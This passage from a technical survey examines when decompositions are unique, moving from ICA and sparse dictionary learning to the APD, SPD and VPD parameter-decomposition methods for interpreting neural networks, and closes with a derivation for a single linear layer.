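where E stands for the average. The subtracted terms are what E[abcd] would be if the variables were Gaussian with the same correlations, so the cumulant of Gaussian variables is zero. It is also zero whenever the variables split into two groups that are independent of each other. (Third-order cumulants are simpler, but they vanish for symmetric distributions.)

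For independent sources, only the cumulants of a source with itself can be nonzero. Call them κ₁, κ₂ and so on, and let q_r be the direction of source r in the whitened data. The cumulants of the whitened data then form a tensor with four indices,

C_ijkl = κ₁ q_i1 q_j1 q_k1 q_l1 + κ₂ q_i2 q_j2 q_k2 q_l2 + … ,

which is a CP decomposition with the same vectors for every index. De Lathauwer and colleagues state that it is essentially unique if at most one κ is zero.

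In the example, κ is −1.5 for the sine wave and −2 for the block wave. Fixing the last two indices of C at 1 gives a slice with rows (−1.22, 0.49) and (0.49, −0.66). Its eigenvectors, (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.87, 0.5), are the directions of the two sources, and the angle of the first is the missing 60 degrees. The covariance matrix of z acts as the other slice in Jennrich's method. It has weight 1 on both sources, while the cumulant slice has weights −0.375 and −1.5.

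Comon's theorem also covers non-Gaussian sources with κ = 0, which this tensor cannot detect. With ten sources, the tensor has 715 distinct entries but the model has only 55 free parameters, so a tensor estimated from finite data will almost never fit the model exactly. Algorithms that measure the misfit differently then return different answers. Gaussian noise adds nothing to the true fourth-order cumulants, but it distorts the whitening, and the fourth-order step cannot correct the resulting errors.

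One can also test whether data have preferred directions before trying to find them. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test for CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors in a shared space. They applied the SVD to the image vectors and then gave each image's entry its own random rotation, which keeps its length but destroys any shared direction. Photographs differed clearly from their rotated copies on two statistics, while images of pure noise did not (p-values of 0.62 and 0.81).

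Zhao and colleagues also proved that Varimax, a rotation criterion from factor analysis, finds the right axes up to order and sign. The proof assumes that the images are independent draws, that the strengths of the concepts in an image are independent of one another, and that each strength has a kurtosis above 3, the value for a Gaussian. Kurtosis is a fourth-order measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. The test on photographs doesn't establish that the concepts are independent, because a distribution can have preferred directions without independent concepts.

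### More sources than measurements

Under superposition there are more sources than measurements. The mixing matrix A then has no inverse, so no linear operation can recover the sources, but A may still be identifiable. Eriksson and Koivunen (2004) proved that the columns of A are determined up to order and scale if every source is non-Gaussian and no two columns are proportional. This holds for any number of sources, so in theory two microphones are enough to find the mixing matrix for any number of speakers. If only fourth-order cumulants are used, the guarantee from Kruskal's theorem is weaker and covers at most 18 sources with ten measurements.

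When there are more sources than measurements, even one Gaussian source can prevent A from being unique. Suppose that two non-Gaussian sources each feed a different measurement, and that each includes Gaussian noise of variance 1. A third source, Gaussian with variance 1, enters both measurements equally, so its column in A is (1, 1). The Gaussian part of the data then has a covariance matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). That matrix is the same if the third source has the column (2, 1) and variance 0.5, and the noise in the other two has variances 0 and 1.5. The data have the same distribution in both cases, so they don't determine the third source's column.

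Knowing A also doesn't determine the values of the sources. With three sources and two measurements, A maps at least one direction to zero, so s can change along that direction without changing x. Choosing among the possible values requires a further assumption, and sparsity is a common one.

### Groups of dependent sources

The horizontal and vertical positions of a point on a steadily turning wheel are uncorrelated but strongly dependent, because either one nearly determines the other. Their joint distribution stays the same under any rotation, so no statistic computed from it can distinguish one pair of perpendicular axes from another. If the data mix several such pairs that are independent of one another, one can recover at most the plane spanned by each pair.

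Independent subspace analysis extends ICA to groups of this kind. *Uniqueness of complex and multidimensional independent component analysis* (Theis, 2004) uses a multivariate form of the Darmois–Skitovich theorem to prove uniqueness when the groups are independent of each other, even if the sources within a group are not. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* shows that the decomposition is unique up to an invertible linear transformation within each group, provided that no group splits further into independent parts. Four fully independent sources fail this condition when grouped in pairs, since they could form the pairs 1-2 and 3-4 or equally well 1-3 and 2-4.

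### Nonlinear mixing

Independence is no longer enough once the mixing can be an arbitrary smooth, invertible function, x = f(s). Darmois gave a simple construction in 1952. For two measurements, define

z = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

The variable z is the fraction of moments with the same first-microphone reading, x₁, when the second microphone's reading is below its current value. Whatever the value of x₁, z is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so z and x₁ are independent. They pass every test for a pair of sources, even though x₁ is a raw mixture. The same construction works with some other function of the two measurements in place of x₁. Requiring non-Gaussian sources doesn't help, because a further transformation can give each variable any distribution.

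Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that infinitely many solutions exist whenever the mixing function is unrestricted. Later work restores uniqueness by using additional information. In one model that Hyvärinen and colleagues review, the distributions of the sources change between known segments of time. The same function must recover independent sources in every segment, so each segment adds constraints. If the changes are strong enough, the sources are determined except for a separate function applied to each one. Cattell's proportional profiles use differences between occasions in the same way.

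### Sparsity instead of independence

Parameter decomposition requires that few parts be active, not that they be independent, so the closest established theory is sparse coding, also called dictionary learning. In sparse coding, each sample is a product y = Aa. The dictionary A has m columns, called elements, and m may exceed the dimension of y. The code a has at most k nonzero entries, whose positions form its support.

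*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) assumes the spark condition, which requires that two different codes with at most k nonzero entries never produce the same sample. This means that every 2k columns of A are linearly independent, so A has Kruskal rank at least 2k. The pentagon model has Kruskal rank 2, so it satisfies the condition when one feature is active at a time but not when two are.

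The data must also contain enough different supports. Samples that use only elements 1 and 2 determine only the plane spanned by those two columns. Samples that use only elements 1 and 3 determine another plane, and the two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of element 1. If elements 1 and 2 are always active together, any two distinct directions in their plane fit the data equally well. The same problem arises for two mechanisms that a network always uses together.

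Hillar and Sommer's theorems require samples from every possible support, meaning every set of k elements that can be active together. With 100 elements and k = 3, there are 161,700 supports. For a given dictionary that meets the spark condition, k + 1 random samples from each support, or 646,800 in total, make the dictionary and the codes unique with probability one. If the supports are also random, about 12.9 million samples keep the risk of failure below 5%. A fixed collection of codes that works for every such dictionary uses k times the square of the number of supports, or 78 billion samples.

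An earlier theorem also needed k + 1 samples per support, but it assumed that the alternative dictionary satisfies the spark condition too. Hillar and Sommer's theorem allows any alternative dictionary of the same size with codes that are at most as dense, which is useful when an optimizer might return anything. Their sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, and they see room for improvement. Still, a language model has too many possible supports to sample them all. Choosing 205 active elements from 9,972, the counts in the VPD decomposition, allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ supports.

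Far fewer samples are needed when the supports are random. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, study a square, invertible dictionary with n elements. Each element is active in each sample with probability θ, independently of everything else, and the nonzero values come from symmetric distributions without heavy tails. If θ lies between 1/n and a small constant, a number of samples proportional to n log n makes the factorization unique with high probability. The theorem rules out only alternative factorizations whose most-used element appears no more often than the most-used true element.

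The proof depends on how often each element is active across the samples. If θ is 0.05 and there are 10,000 samples, each element is active in about 500 of them, and two elements are active together in about 25. A mixture of the two is therefore nonzero in at least about 950 samples, even if the values cancel wherever they overlap. This makes the true elements the sparsest patterns that any linear combination of the measurements can produce. If two elements were always active together, their mixture would be no denser than either one, and the proof would fail. The theorem therefore relies on independent activation as well as sparsity, and its low sample requirement depends on that independence.

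No theorem of this kind can require far fewer samples when θ is near 1/n, since every element must appear in at least one sample. Finding the dictionary efficiently is harder than proving it unique. The algorithm by Spielman and colleagues solves a series of linear programs and provably works with about n² log² n samples and at most about √n active elements per sample. Adamczak (2016) proved in *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm* that a version of it needs only about n log n samples, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. All these results assume exact data and exactly sparse codes. Sparse autoencoders fit their dictionaries only approximately, so these results don't guarantee that runs from different seeds will agree.

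### Approximate agreement between runs

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, replace exact uniqueness with a tolerance. A model's representation is its activations at some layer, as a function of the input. They call it statistically ε-nearly identifiable if any two optimal training runs give the same representation up to a simple transformation and an error of at most ε on almost every input. Structural identifiability also requires the representation to match the hidden factors behind the data. The definition of uniqueness for parameter decomposition is closer to statistical identifiability, because it compares valid decompositions with one another rather than with a hidden truth.

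The first theorem by Nelson and colleagues assumes that training fixes the outputs of the whole network, and that the map from the chosen layer to the output changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The representation is then determined up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). This error rises steeply when L is small, and the square root is already 0.14 at L = 0.01. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on distances is hard to test.

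A second theorem adds whitening and ICA. If the representation is ε-nearly identifiable up to an invertible linear map, whitening and ICA reduce the remaining freedom to reordering and sign changes, with a new error of Kε + K′ε². The constants K and K′ depend on the covariance of the representation and on the score that ICA maximizes. Gaussian representations remain a problem because every rotation of a white Gaussian representation gets the same score, so no finite constants could work.

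### Independence of mechanisms

Matthes, Han and Shen (2026), in *Mechanistic Independence*, define factors by what they do to the observations rather than by statistical independence, which depends on how often factors occur together. The factors can therefore be correlated. They assume that a smooth, locally invertible function maps factors to observations, and that each factor can vary freely around any point. Their criteria concern the function's Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, which shows which observations change when a factor changes slightly.

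- Under Type D, no two factors affect the same observation. In an image, each factor controls its own set of pixels.
- Type M lets these sets overlap, as long as neither contains the other. The learned Jacobian must have no more nonzero entries than the true one. A learned direction that mixes several true ones must also affect every observation that any of them affects, which excludes cancellation.
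- Type S requires that the Jacobian has the fewest nonzero entries only when its coordinates line up with the true factors.

Two linear examples show how the overlap matters. Suppose one factor changes pixels 1 to 3 and the other changes pixels 3 to 5, all by the same amount. The Jacobian has six nonzero entries. Subtracting one factor from the other cancels pixel 3 but leaves four pixels, so every mixed pair of directions has at least seven nonzero entries, and Type S holds. If the factors change pixels 1 to 3 and pixels 2 to 4 instead, their difference affects only pixels 1 and 4. Pairing it with either original factor gives five nonzero entries rather than six, so the sparsest description wrongly mixes the factors. The Type M theorem doesn't apply either, even though neither set of pixels contains the other, because the difference relies on cancellation at pixels 2 and 3.

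For all three types, the learned function must cover the true observations, be smooth and locally invertible, and have the same number of factors and satisfy the same criterion as the true function. No true factor may split further by that criterion. The theorems then guarantee that the learned function recovers each factor near any given point, up to the order of the factors and an invertible transformation within each one. Recovery over the whole space requires further conditions, such as that the region of possible factor values has no holes. Matthes and colleagues note that the Type S criterion is intractable to optimize directly.

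### The results side by side

| Result | Assumption | What is recovered | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitening | Uncorrelated sources with finite variance | Mixing matrix up to a rotation | The whole rotation |
| Comon | Independent sources, at most one Gaussian; invertible mixing | Mixing matrix and sources | Order, scale, sign |
| The same with several Gaussian sources | Independent sources; invertible mixing | Each non-Gaussian source; the space of the Gaussian ones | Rotation among the Gaussian sources |
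| De Lathauwer and colleagues | Independent sources, at most one with zero fourth-order cumulant; independent mixing columns | Mixing matrix and, without noise, sources | Order, scale, sign |
| Eriksson and Koivunen | Independent non-Gaussian sources, in any number; no proportional mixing columns | Mixing matrix | Order, scale, sign; values of the sources if they outnumber the measurements |
| Independent subspace analysis | Independent groups that do not split further; invertible mixing | Subspace of each group | Order of groups; basis within each |
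| Hyvarinen and Pajunen | Independent sources; unrestricted nonlinear mixing | No individual source | Infinitely many solutions |
| Hillar and Sommer | Every 2k columns independent; k + 1 random samples from every support | Dictionary and codes | Order, scale, sign |
| Spielman and colleagues | Square invertible dictionary; independent random supports; about n log n samples | Dictionary and codes, with high probability | Order, scale, sign |
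| Nelson and colleagues, with ICA | Representation nearly fixed up to a linear map; ICA score with a clear optimum | Representation within a tolerance | Order, sign, a small error |
| Matthes and colleagues | Type D, M or S; factors that do not split further; smooth, locally invertible functions | Each factor as a block | Order; invertible maps within each block |

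## How ablation-based methods search for mechanisms

APD, SPD and VPD have no formula for the decomposition, unlike Jennrich's method, which computes it from the eigenvectors of a matrix. They start from random parts and use gradient descent to adjust them in small steps that lower a loss, which is the sum of the penalties for violating the requirements. For these methods, a decomposition is unique if every other decomposition has a higher loss, not counting those that only reorder or rescale its parts. If several decompositions tie for the lowest loss, which one the method returns depends on the random start.

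### APD: ranking components by their gradients

APD uses C parameter components P₁, …, P_C, each with as many entries as θ. Braun and colleagues estimate that the memory cost could grow, in the worst case, with the square of the number of weights. The first term of the loss makes the components add up to the network's N weights:

L_faithfulness = (1/N) ‖θ − (P₁ + … + P_C)‖².

The next step is to estimate which components an input x needs. Testing every combination of ablations would take too many runs of the network, so APD uses gradients. The attribution of component c is

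A_c(x) = √( average over outputs o of (∇f_o(x; θ) · P_c)² ),

where ∇f_o is the gradient of output o with respect to the weights. The dot product is a first-order estimate of how much that output would change if P_c were gone.

APD then keeps the k components with the largest attributions. With s_c(x) = 1 for these and 0 for the rest, it runs the network again with the weights κ(x) = s₁(x)P₁ + … + s_C(x)P_C and compares the outputs:

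L_minimality = D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ(x))).

D measures the difference between two outputs. It can be the mean squared error or, for language models, the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

The last term favours low rank. Rank changes only in whole steps, so gradient descent cannot lower it gradually. APD instead penalizes λ_clm, the m-th singular value of component c in weight matrix l:

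L_simplicity = Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l Σ_m |λ_clm|^p, with p between 0 and 1.

For example, singular values of 1 and 0 have the same sum of squares as two singular values of 0.71. With p = 0.5, the penalty is 1 for the first pair and 1.68 for the second, so it favours rank one. The full loss is L_faithfulness + βL_minimality + αL_simplicity.

Braun and colleagues derive this loss from the minimum description length principle, which prefers the shortest description of the data. To describe what the network does on one input, we list the components it needs. Naming one of C components takes log₂C bits, and recording its attribution takes α bits for each unit of rank:

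L_MDL(x) = Σ over needed components (log₂C + α · rank(P_c)).

Two rank-one components that always act together take 2 log₂C + 2α bits to describe when listed separately, but only log₂C + 2α when merged. If they often act separately, merging them adds α unnecessary bits on every input that needs only one.

In practice, k is the hardest setting to choose, because the right number of active components is usually unknown. In a toy model with 100 inputs, each active 1% of the time, Braun and colleagues chose an average of 1.28 components per input so that batches (sets of inputs processed together) almost never had more active inputs than components. APD divided one matrix of this model into about 100 parts, while SPD found a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues believe a poor choice of k caused APD to divide the matrix this way.

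Gradient-based estimates of the effect of removing a component can also be badly wrong. Attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a text, uses a softmax function to turn scores into weights that sum to 1. If one of two scores is 20 higher than the other, its weight is almost exactly 1, and small changes to the scores have almost no effect on the weights. A component that produces the whole gap between the scores then has an attribution near zero, yet removing it cuts the weight to one half.

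### Why ablation must work in any combination

L_minimality tests only one ablation per input, which removes all the unselected components together. A decomposition unrelated to the network can pass this test perfectly. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme version of the expert-network counterexample, with one made-up component for every data point. Component θ_x reproduces the network's output on data point x and has importance 1 there and 0 everywhere else. As before, a filler component that no data point needs makes the components sum to θ. The components amount to a lookup table of the training data, which anyone could build without looking inside the network.

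The smallest example is a network with a single weight, y = 3x, and two data points, x = 1 and x = 2. The lookup table contains θ₁ = 3 for the first data point, θ₂ = 3 for the second and a filler of −3. On x = 1, θ₁ alone gives the correct output, 3. Leaving in θ₂ as well gives 6, and adding half the filler to both gives 4.5. Requiring the correct output under every combination of ablations therefore excludes the lookup table but allows the decomposition with the single component 3.

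This requirement also lets explanations of different inputs be combined. If the components in S₁ explain the output on x₁ and those in S₂ explain the output on x₂, the network with both sets should give the right output on both inputs. In the lookup table, the two sets together give a weight of 6, which is wrong for both data points.

The components θ₂ and −3 are a cancelling pair. On x = 1, removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the output by 3. If components counted as unimportant whenever they could be removed together without effect, no decomposition could be unique, because we could add P and −P to any decomposition, for any vector P, without adding any important components. Under the stricter requirement, P and −P both count as important wherever removing only one would change the output, so adding them increases the number of important components. Two real mechanisms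 that cancel on some input also both count as important there, although removing both would not change the output.

APD doesn't train on this requirement directly, but its attributions are a rough substitute. Two components whose effects cancel still each have a large attribution. In the one-weight network, all three components of the lookup table have an attribution of 3 on x = 1, so APD has no basis for selecting θ₁ alone. Braun and colleagues did ablate random combinations of inactive components, but only to check a finished decomposition.

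### SPD: training on random ablations

SPD uses random ablations during training. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of C subcomponents U_cV_cᵀ, where C can exceed the rank of W, and keeps APD's faithfulness loss.

The causal importance g_c(x) replaces top-k selection. Measuring it directly would take too many ablations, so SPD trains a small neural network for each subcomponent to predict it. This network's only input is V_c · a, where a is the activation vector that enters W. A final function clips the network's output to the range from 0 to 1.

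At each training step, SPD draws a random number r_c between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent and computes a mask m_c, the multiplier for that subcomponent:

m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c.

The mask always lies between g_c(x) and 1, so at an importance of 0.95, for example, SPD removes at most 5% of the subcomponent. The masked matrix is W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + … + m_CU_CV_Cᵀ, and the stochastic reconstruction loss is

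L_stochastic = average over S draws of D(f(x; W′), f(x; W)).

One draw per step (S = 1) was enough. A layerwise version, L_layerwise, masks one matrix at a time, which makes the training signal less noisy.

These terms alone would allow every importance to be 1, since nothing would then change. SPD therefore adds a penalty on importance, summed over the subcomponents of all matrices:

L_importance = Σ_c g_c(x)^p, with p > 0.

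The full loss is

L_SPD = L_faithfulness + β₁L_stochastic + β₂L_layerwise + β₃L_importance.

In the one-weight network, the lookup table now has a high loss. On x = 1, the masked weight is 3 + 3r₂ − 3r₃, where r₂ and r₃ are the random masks of θ₂ and the filler. This averages to the correct value, 3, but the output has a mean squared error of 1.5. Giving all three parts an importance of 1 would remove the error but triple the importance penalty. A single subcomponent of weight 3 has no error and an importance penalty of 1.

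SPD also avoids a conflict in APD between the simplicity penalty and the requirement that the components sum to θ. The penalty shrinks the singular values of components, and other components have to make up the difference. SPD penalizes subcomponents for how often the network needs them, not for their size.

The exponent p can exceed 1 in SPD, although in a sparse autoencoder this would reward splitting features. With p = 2, replacing one feature of activation 1 with two of activation 0.5 lowers the autoencoder's penalty from 1 to 0.5. Splitting an SPD subcomponent into two halves raises the penalty from about 1 to about 2, because the output still depends on both halves and each has an importance near 1.

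Bushnaq and colleagues argue that any β₃ above zero should make the desired decomposition a global optimum under ideal conditions, with no batch noise, perfect numerical precision and no influence from inactive mechanisms. But other decompositions can be equally optimal. For example, if the subcomponents in a block always act together, rotating them within the block changes neither the reconstruction nor the importances.

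### VPD: searching for the worst ablation

Christensen and Riggs (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to small transformers and to part of the language model GPT-2-small. VPD, the next method, makes the sum of the parts exact by adding a remainder, or Delta component, to each matrix:

Δ = W − (U₁V₁ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ).

The importance of Δ is always 0, so the network must work with Δ fully or partly ablated on every input. Weights that matter to the output can't stay in Δ without raising the reconstruction loss. Since Δ can have any rank, VPD also keeps it small by adding a penalty L_Δ, the mean square of its entries.

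SPD predicts importances with separate small networks, so its predictions can't reflect how subcomponents in different layers can affect one another's importance. VPD instead uses a single eight-layer transformer, which takes as input the activations entering all 24 matrices of the decomposed language model and predicts 38,912 importances at every position in the text.

The main change is to the masks. Random masks test the average case, but the requirement covers every case, and the error can be much larger in the worst case. Suppose a decomposition wrongly marks 100 cancelling pairs as unimportant on some input, where one member of each pair raises the same output by a and the other lowers it by a. With random masks, each pair contributes an error with mean 0 and mean square a²/6. These errors mostly cancel, so the total has a mean square of about 17a². If a mask instead keeps every member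 that raises the output and removes every member that lowers it, the error is 100a, and its square is 10,000a², 600 times as large.

VPD therefore adds a loss for the most damaging masks it can find:

L_adversarial = maximum over r of the average over the batch of D(f(x; W′), f(x; W)).

Finding the true maximum error takes too much computation, so VPD keeps one set of values r throughout training and updates it three times per batch in the direction that increases the error, clipping every value to between 0 and 1. Each value is tied to a position in the batch and carries over to the next text in that position. For evaluation, the search restarts on each batch and uses the same values for all its texts. Without such limits, the search could exploit harmless interference between circuits in superposition.

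VPD keeps random masks in the loss, partly because they prevent training from stalling at the start. For both kinds of mask, it masks a random selection of the 24 matrices at a time and leaves the others whole, which exposes the decomposition to a wider variety of ablations.

### Ping-pong superposition and the frequency penalty

SPD tries to keep its parts simple by requiring each to have rank one. But a sum of several rank-one circuits can itself have rank one, and *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) shows by construction that this can happen throughout a network.

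In Gibson's network, exactly one of many circuits runs on each input. The neurons of each layer form blocks, and the input includes codes for two of them, i and j. The data alternate between blocks i and j from one layer to the next. In each layer, a large negative bias switches off every block except the one in use, so every pair of blocks can have its own circuit without interference from the others. In the version that Bushnaq and colleagues discuss, layers only 21 neurons wide hold 64 rank-one circuits, in groups of eight that share their origin or target neurons.

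If each of eight blocks is a single neuron, the weights between the blocks of two successive layers form an 8×8 matrix. The entry in column i and row j belongs to the circuit that goes from block i to block j. There are at least three ways to decompose this matrix.

- Each of the 64 entries can be a subcomponent. An input needs only the entry of its own circuit.
- Each of the eight columns can be a subcomponent. Only neuron i is active, so the other seven columns multiply zero.
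- Each of the eight rows can be a subcomponent. The bias switches off every target neuron except j, so the other seven rows have no effect.

All three decompositions add up to the matrix, allow ablation in any combination and need one subcomponent per input. The importance penalty is therefore the same for all three and does not favor separating the 64 circuits. If two circuits sometimes ran on the same input, merging them would lower the penalty, because they would count as one subcomponent instead of two.

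VPD breaks this tie by penalizing subcomponents that the network needs often. Let s_c be the sum of g_c^p over all positions in a batch of B texts with T positions each. It is roughly the number of times the batch needs subcomponent c. The two penalties are then

L_importance = (1/BT) Σ_c s_c

L_frequency = (1/BT) Σ_c s_c log₂(1 + s_c).

Suppose one subcomponent combines two circuits, each needed at 500 positions, with no position needing both. Before division by BT, the importance penalty is 1,000 whether or not the subcomponent is split. The frequency penalty is 1,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 9,967, for the merged subcomponent, and 2 × 500 × log₂(501), or about 8,969, for the two separate ones. Splitting lowers the penalty by about 1 per use. In the ping-pong example, with equally common circuits, splitting a column or row into eight entries lowers it by about 3 per use, so the penalty favors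 the 64-part decomposition.

Circuits that overlap too much still merge. VPD gives the frequency penalty half the weight of the importance penalty. With that ratio, the two circuits in the example stay separate only if they coincide at fewer than about 75 of their 500 positions.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by numerical precision. An error in a stored subcomponent does damage every time the network uses it, so subcomponents used more often must be stored more precisely to keep the total damage below a fixed limit. The number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of the number of uses. However, they say they chose the formula largely through trial and error and are not confident that it is the best one. They introduced the penalty because, in some decompositions, a single subcomponent seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when its inner activation was strongly positive and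 the other when it was strongly negative.

The frequency penalty can also split a subcomponent that seems to have only one function. Suppose that U(a + b)ᵀ responds the same way to inputs along two perpendicular directions, a and b, and that these inputs never occur together. The penalty favours separate subcomponents Uaᵀ and Ubᵀ, even if the rest of the network does not distinguish between them. Whether this split reveals two mechanisms or divides one depends on how we define simplicity.

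The complete VPD loss, with the weights that Bushnaq and colleagues used, is

L_VPD = 0.5 L_adversarial + 0.5 L_stochastic + 0.0002 L_importance + 0.0001 L_frequency + 10⁷ L_Δ.

### Clustering subcomponents into components

Larger mechanisms are made up of several subcomponents, which must be grouped into parameter components. APD forms whole components during training. SPD leaves the grouping to the researcher, which is easy in toy models whose mechanisms are known. VPD clusters the subcomponents after training, using a description length similar to APD's.

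A group counts as important at a position if any of its subcomponents has an importance above 0.01 there. For k groups, the cost is

L_MDL = Σ_i s_i (log₂k + α r_i),

where s_i is the number of positions at which group i is important and r_i is its total rank. As in APD, log₂k is the cost of naming a group and α is the price of each unit of rank.

For two equally common subcomponents, let q be the probability that one is important when the other is. When k is large, merging them lowers the cost if

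α < (q / (1 − q)) · (log₂k) / 2.

With the 9,972 subcomponents in use in the VPD decomposition, two subcomponents merge at the start of clustering if they coincide more than 13% of the time when α = 1, 60% when α = 10, and 94% when α = 100. Subcomponents that always coincide (q = 1) merge for any α, so clustering recombines the always-active subcomponents of a block, and how training rotated them no longer matters. But Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used clusters in their analyses because most subcomponents already seemed interpretable. The sum of a block also doesn't show whether its individual subcomponents are unique.

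The clustering algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges groups to minimize an objective. At each step it ranks the possible mergers by the objective value each would give and picks one at random, strongly favoring the lowest, because always choosing the lowest could lead to a poor final grouping. It continues until one group remains, then returns to the point where mergers stopped lowering the objective. Because the choice of mergers is random, different runs can return different components from the same subcomponents.

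This procedure counts subcomponents as used together only when they are used at the same position in a text. An induction head, a circuit that continues a repeated phrase, may use its query and key subcomponents at different positions, so the procedure might never merge them. Clustering after training also makes the ablation requirement stricter than necessary, because VPD masks two subcomponents independently even if they will later form one component that needs only a single shared mask.

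### Choices that can change the answer

The requirements don't completely determine the loss, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they made several choices for practical reasons, including the choice of the exponent p. The ideal penalty would count the important subcomponents. Small values of p come closest to a count, but large values make training easier, so VPD lowers p steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. In SPD's toy models, p was 1 or 2.

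The value of p matters when one subcomponent can replace another. Suppose an output is capped at 1, and subcomponents A and B each contribute 1 to it. The output stays at 1 as long as their masks add up to at least 1. Importances of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5 therefore all satisfy the ablation requirement, but their penalties differ.

| Importances of A and B | Penalty at p = 2 | Penalty at p = 1 | Penalty at p = 0.4 |
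|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.52 |

As p falls, the even split has the lowest loss at first, but later A alone and B alone tie for the lowest loss.

The loss weights determine how much error is acceptable in exchange for fewer subcomponents. VPD's training batches had 32,768 positions. With the weights above, if a subcomponent is important at 1% of them, making it important at one more position adds a penalty of about 0.0012. That is worthwhile only if it lowers the average of the two reconstruction losses, summed over the positions it affects, by more than this penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the decomposition collapses if the importance weight is too high, and that too many subcomponents stay active if it is too low.

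Batch size also affects the frequency penalty, because s_c counts uses within a batch. Doubling the batch size adds about 1 to the logarithm in the penalty. With VPD's weights, this has the same effect as raising the importance weight from 0.0002 to 0.0003.

Even the function that cuts importances off at 0 can affect the result. In SPD, it let values fall slightly below 0, so masks could be negative. In one toy model, a high importance weight caused SPD to split a component into too many subcomponents. The splitting largely disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues prevented negative masks. They did not search carefully for a good value of α in the clustering step, and they say the resulting components may not be the best grouping.

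When Braun and colleagues introduced APD, they raised a further problem with using rank to measure simplicity. Rank depends on how a network's architecture divides its computation into layers. If two networks perform essentially the same computation, one in a single layer and the other over several, the second can have a higher total rank and seem more complex.

The frequency penalty corrects one known failure of rank, but rank may have others. Bushnaq and colleagues write that the field still lacks a "principled, general-purpose measure of the computational simplicity" of a subcomponent. They regard the rank limit and the frequency penalty as stand-ins and see no reason to think they are the best ones. Both stand-ins also describe the weights needed for an input, whereas the eventual goal is a short description of the computation those weights perform.

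## What fixes the parts of a single layer

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a uniqueness theorem for APD, SPD or VPD. The closest result, by Grillo and Montúfar, is about whether a network's function determines its weights, which is a separate question. In their work on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components" rather than a single best set.

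The new derivation below shows precisely when the decomposition is unique in the simplest case, a single linear layer y = Wa whose output must stay exactly the same under every permitted ablation.

### When an input does not need a part

On an activation vector a, subcomponent c adds U_c(V_c · a) to the output. Multiplying the subcomponent by a mask m changes the output by (1 − m)U_c(V_c · a) in size. If its causal importance is below 1, m can be below 1, so this change must be zero. Since U_c is not zero,

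V_c · a = 0.

A subcomponent is therefore unnecessary for an input only if the input's activation is orthogonal to the subcomponent's read vector. Importances are then always 0 or 1, so the exponent p in the importance penalty has no effect.

An input a needs one subcomponent for each nonzero entry in Vᵀa. Averaged over inputs, this count, L0, is f(V₁) + f(V₂) + … , where f(v) is the fraction of inputs for which v · a is not zero. Minimality therefore favours read vectors that are orthogonal to as many inputs as possible.

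This condition doesn't depend on the write vectors because we must be able to ablate any combination of unneeded subcomponents without changing the output. If we only required this for ablating all of them together, their contributions could cancel without each being zero. Such cancellation requires linearly dependent write vectors, so the two requirements are equivalent when the write vectors are independent.

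The same reasoning applies to VPD's remainder Δ, which always has importance 0. It must satisfy Δa = 0 for every input a, so if the inputs span the whole space, Δ is zero and the subcomponents add up to W.

### How the inputs determine the read vectors

Suppose that a has d dimensions and that W maps no direction to zero. A square matrix with this property is invertible. If we use d subcomponents, their read vectors must be linearly independent, and any independent set will do, because we can always choose the write vectors as

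U = WV⁻ᵀ,

which gives UVᵀ = W. The requirement that the parts add up to the weights therefore doesn't favour any set of read vectors over another. The inputs alone determine V, and W then determines U. Two layers with different weights but the same inputs have the same optimal read vectors.

This is a form of dictionary learning. Let D = V⁻ᵀ, with columns d₁, …, d_d. Then a = D(Vᵀa), so D is a dictionary and Vᵀa is the code for a. Minimality makes this code sparse. Dictionary learning is called complete when the dictionary's columns are linearly independent. *BLISS* (2026) defines solutions to the complete problem as equivalent if they differ only in order and scale. An invertible dictionary gives every activation exactly one code, so the spark condition of Hillar and Sommer holds.

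The write vector U_c equals Wd_c, the layer's response to the dictionary element d_c. The read vector V_c is orthogonal to all the other elements, so it usually doesn't point along d_c, the element that activates it.

Using more than d subcomponents can't lower L0, because some d of their read vectors must be independent. We can keep those d subcomponents, recompute their write vectors and drop the rest. A linear layer that has 768 inputs and discards no input direction therefore has exactly 768 parts in its best decomposition, even if we allow more.

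### A two-dimensional example

Let W = 5I, the 2×2 identity matrix multiplied by 5. Its singular values are equal, so the SVD doesn't determine a unique basis. The table shows the average L0 for two choices of read vectors.

| Inputs | Read vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Read vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along (1, 0) or (0, 1), equally often | 1 | 2 | The axes |
| Along (1, 0) or (1, 1), equally often | 1.5 | 1.5 | (1, −1) and (0, 1), with L0 of 1 |
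| Spread evenly over all directions | 2 | 2 | Every independent pair ties |
| Two independent uniform sources, one per axis, always active | 2 | 2 | Every independent pair ties |

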